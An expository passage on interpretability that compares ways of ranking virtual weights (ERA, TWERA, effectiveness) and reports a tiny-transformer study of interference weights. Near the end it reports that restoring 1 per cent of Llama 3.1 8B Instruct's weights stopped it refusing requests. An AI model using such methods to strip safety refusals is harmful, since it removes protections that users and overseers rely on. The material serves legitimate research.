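Ameisen and colleagues had already found this problem in their 18-layer model. They listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features those weights connected it to were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Because so many features share the residual stream, two that never occur together can easily have a large virtual weight between them.

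Their main remedy uses co-activation, which is how often, and how strongly, two features are active on the same token. Write aᵢ for the activation of the source feature, aⱼ for the activation of the target, V for the virtual weight and E for an average over many tokens of text. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

ERA = E[aᵢ, counted only where aⱼ > 0] × V

This resembles the average contribution pw of a word in a bag-of-words model, except that ERA counts the source only on tokens where the target is also active.

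Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues preferred a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) × V

If every activation is either 0 or 1, the fraction is the share of the target's tokens on which the source is also active.

To see how the measures differ, suppose the source is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens and every activation is 0 or 1.

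| Target | Tokens with the target | Tokens with both | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.083 |
| C | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

A has the largest virtual weight but never occurs with the source, so both measures give it zero. C is active on half of all tokens and on half of the source's tokens, so C and the source are not associated. ERA still ranks C first because C is common. TWERA ranks B first because the source is active on most of B's tokens.

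When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. The sensible connections from the original list, including one to a feature about ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top.

TWERA deletes interference, but it can also give high values to very small virtual weights. In the table, B ranks first despite having the smallest virtual weight of the three, and Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values in their model. In such cases, the ranking mostly reflects which features occur together in the text, which a researcher could find out without looking at the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) criticises TWERA because its values can diverge from the actual weights and depend on the dataset.

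TWERA also handles inhibition badly. Suppose A's virtual weight were −2 and the source kept A off. The two features would never be active together, so both measures would still be zero, even though the connection had suppressed A on all 100 tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the text to 10,000 addition problems. They gave these to Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked only at features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense without reweighting. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had positive weights to features for sums ending in 5. The restriction works because it removes most pairs of features that are never active together, but the resulting description covers only addition.

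TWERA has also passed a small practical test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes groups of three to five features that look alike, but only one in each group changes the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. For example, suppressing one feature about the colour green changes the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing another green feature has no effect. The ineffective feature's strongest TWERA connections are to features about writing colours as numerical codes.

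The researchers asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to guess the effective feature in ten such groups. They scored each guess from 0, if the right feature came first, to 1, if it came last, so random guessing would average 0.5. The model averaged 0.457 when given examples of text that activate each feature, and 0.381 when also given the features' TWERA connections. The improvement is modest and the sample is small, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

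### Measuring the weights of a tiny language model

TWERA can suggest which weights are interference, but confirming it requires measuring how each weight affects the model's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer small enough to make the measurement practical. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code.

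They then replaced the model's nonlinear block with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores. These weights, plus a term for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the original model's output exactly. There are about 331 million of them, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

One group of these weights connects the current token directly to the scores for possible next tokens. This part of the network is an ordinary linear model with a present-or-absent feature for each token, so badly chosen features can't explain its strange weights.

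Turner and colleagues scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the score of a token j, it is

½ × w² × E[s² × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. The formula estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, with and without the weight.

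Effectiveness depends on the size of the weight and the frequency of its source, as does the squared standardised weight of a word in a bag of words. It has an extra factor, pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which is close to zero if the model already gives token j a probability near zero. For a source that occurs on one token in 1,000, a weight of 5 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0000001. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of about 0.0003, roughly 2,600 times as much.

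A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when that weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Helpfulness is the more direct measure of whether a weight is interference. Calculating it takes little compute for weights that lead directly to next-token scores, but a lot for other weights. It also takes a lot of text, because a typical weight lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others.

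### Why "utions" tops the list for "IN"

The study's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model processes in pieces. After the piece "IN", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is a positive weight to "utions", which can only make the predictions worse because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

In practice, the weight from "IN" to "utions" does very little harm, because other parts of the network lower the score of "utions". It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also plausible endings in capital letters.

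The defender's usual remedy, multiplying each weight by how often its feature occurs, would not have corrected this list. The activation frequency of "IN" is the same for every possible next token, so the multiplication would shrink all its weights by the same factor and leave "utions" at the top. To correct the list, a reader also has to know which tokens are plausible after "IN".

For some features, large virtual weights aren't misleading. One such feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights, which are very helpful, go to the East Asian full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights lower the scores of tokens such as " European". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the top of the list.

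Sorting weights by effectiveness gives less clear results with a feature for the ends of French and other European words. The feature's largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script, and sorting moves these down. But some of the most harmful weights stay near the top, mixed with helpful ones, because a weight that changes the predictions a lot can make them worse.

The hardest feature to interpret is strongly active only on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but those positions also affect the feature through the attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and the two effects almost exactly cancel. The large weights therefore don't show that the feature detects position. The direct weight from the line-break token is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other kinds of blank space.

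Turner and colleagues eventually found that the attention layer raises the feature's activation on line breaks and other blank space whenever the surrounding text looks like the right kind of code. The negative weights keep the feature off for everything except line breaks. Anyone reading the largest weights one by one would miss this, much as they would misread "hunting" in the film model.

### How many weights matter

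Across the whole network, most virtual weights do very little. Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and tested the model on new text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). A rise of 0.01 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 1 per cent less probability. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every stage.

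The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. Within each kind of virtual weight, the most effective helpful weight in the sample was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together, with no natural gap at which to set a threshold.

Even so, removing interference left too many weights for a person to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness. Some of these may be helpful only by chance, but those whose helpfulness is statistically distinguishable from zero would still amount to tens of millions across the whole network.

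The count overstates the problem, because most helpful weights help very little. About 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. But 2.4 per cent of 331 million is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

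Turner and colleagues doubt that scoring weights better would help much. They suspect that the features are the problem, since a description based on single tokens could need millions of weights, while one based on, say, languages or parts of speech might need few. They also acknowledge that some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and that their measurements don't scale well to the largest models. Their model was still improving when training stopped, so more training might have corrected some of the harmful weights. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

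### A different cause from rare training examples

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is at the top of a list and matters little to the model's overall performance, like the weight on R, the token that occurred in only three documents. The causes are different, though. R's weight was unreliable because three documents are little evidence of what R means. A token in the tiny model's vocabulary occurs about 24,000 times in the training text on average, so if "IN" is at all typical, the text contained plenty of evidence that "utions" doesn't follow it.

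In an ordinary logistic regression, an unpenalised weight from "IN" to "utions" would fall towards minus infinity, because "utions" never follows "IN" (a case of separation). The transformer instead ended up with a large positive weight, because it can't set that weight separately. It calculates all 16.8 million direct weights from tokens to next tokens from about 2.1 million numbers. Changing the 256 numbers for "IN" to lower its weight to "utions" will usually change many of its other 4,095 weights too.

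The training signal to lower this weight is also very weak. Each time "IN" occurs and some other token comes next, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight equals the probability the model gave to "utions". If other parts of the network have already reduced that probability to 0.00001, the slope is 20,000 times smaller than at a probability of 0.2. Training is therefore unlikely to correct this weight if doing so would make a useful weight worse.

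Training can leave both R's weight and the interference weight for "utions" far from any sensible value with almost no effect on the loss, because these weights so seldom change a prediction that matters to the loss. R is a rare token, and "utions" is almost never a plausible output when the source is active. Without a penalty, raising R's weight from 4 to 5 changes the total training loss by only 0.03, while raising F's weight by 1 from its best value increases the loss by 19.

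Rarity can still affect where compression harms a network. *Why Larger Models Learn More* trained networks of different sizes on an artificial mixture of tasks. The smaller networks used their neurons for common or simple tasks and did badly on rare and complex ones, even when they were large enough in principle to do better. Larger networks had less interference between tasks.

An auditor needs to know whether interference weights are safe to ignore. They are part of the network's calculation, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. On unusual text, the parts of the network that normally lower the score of "utions" might not do so, and the weight could then affect the output, as a rare trigger can. Olah and colleagues think it likely that researchers assessing a model's safety can mostly ignore interference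 weights, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to find the weights that matter. It trains a ranking of a network's parts by repeatedly keeping a different number of them and measuring the result, so the ranking reflects how the parts work in combination. The researchers applied this method to the changes that later training had made to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Restoring 1 per cent of the model's weights to their earlier values stopped it refusing requests and left its other abilities intact. The method ranked the model's own parameters, which are far fewer than the virtual weights between its features would be.

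A more radical option is to train a network from the start so that nearly all its weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) finds that such models use simpler circuits for particular tasks than ordinary models do. Turner and colleagues cite a later replication by Drori, which found that the small circuits researchers extract from these models can misrepresent how the models work. The models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the original paper concludes that they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.
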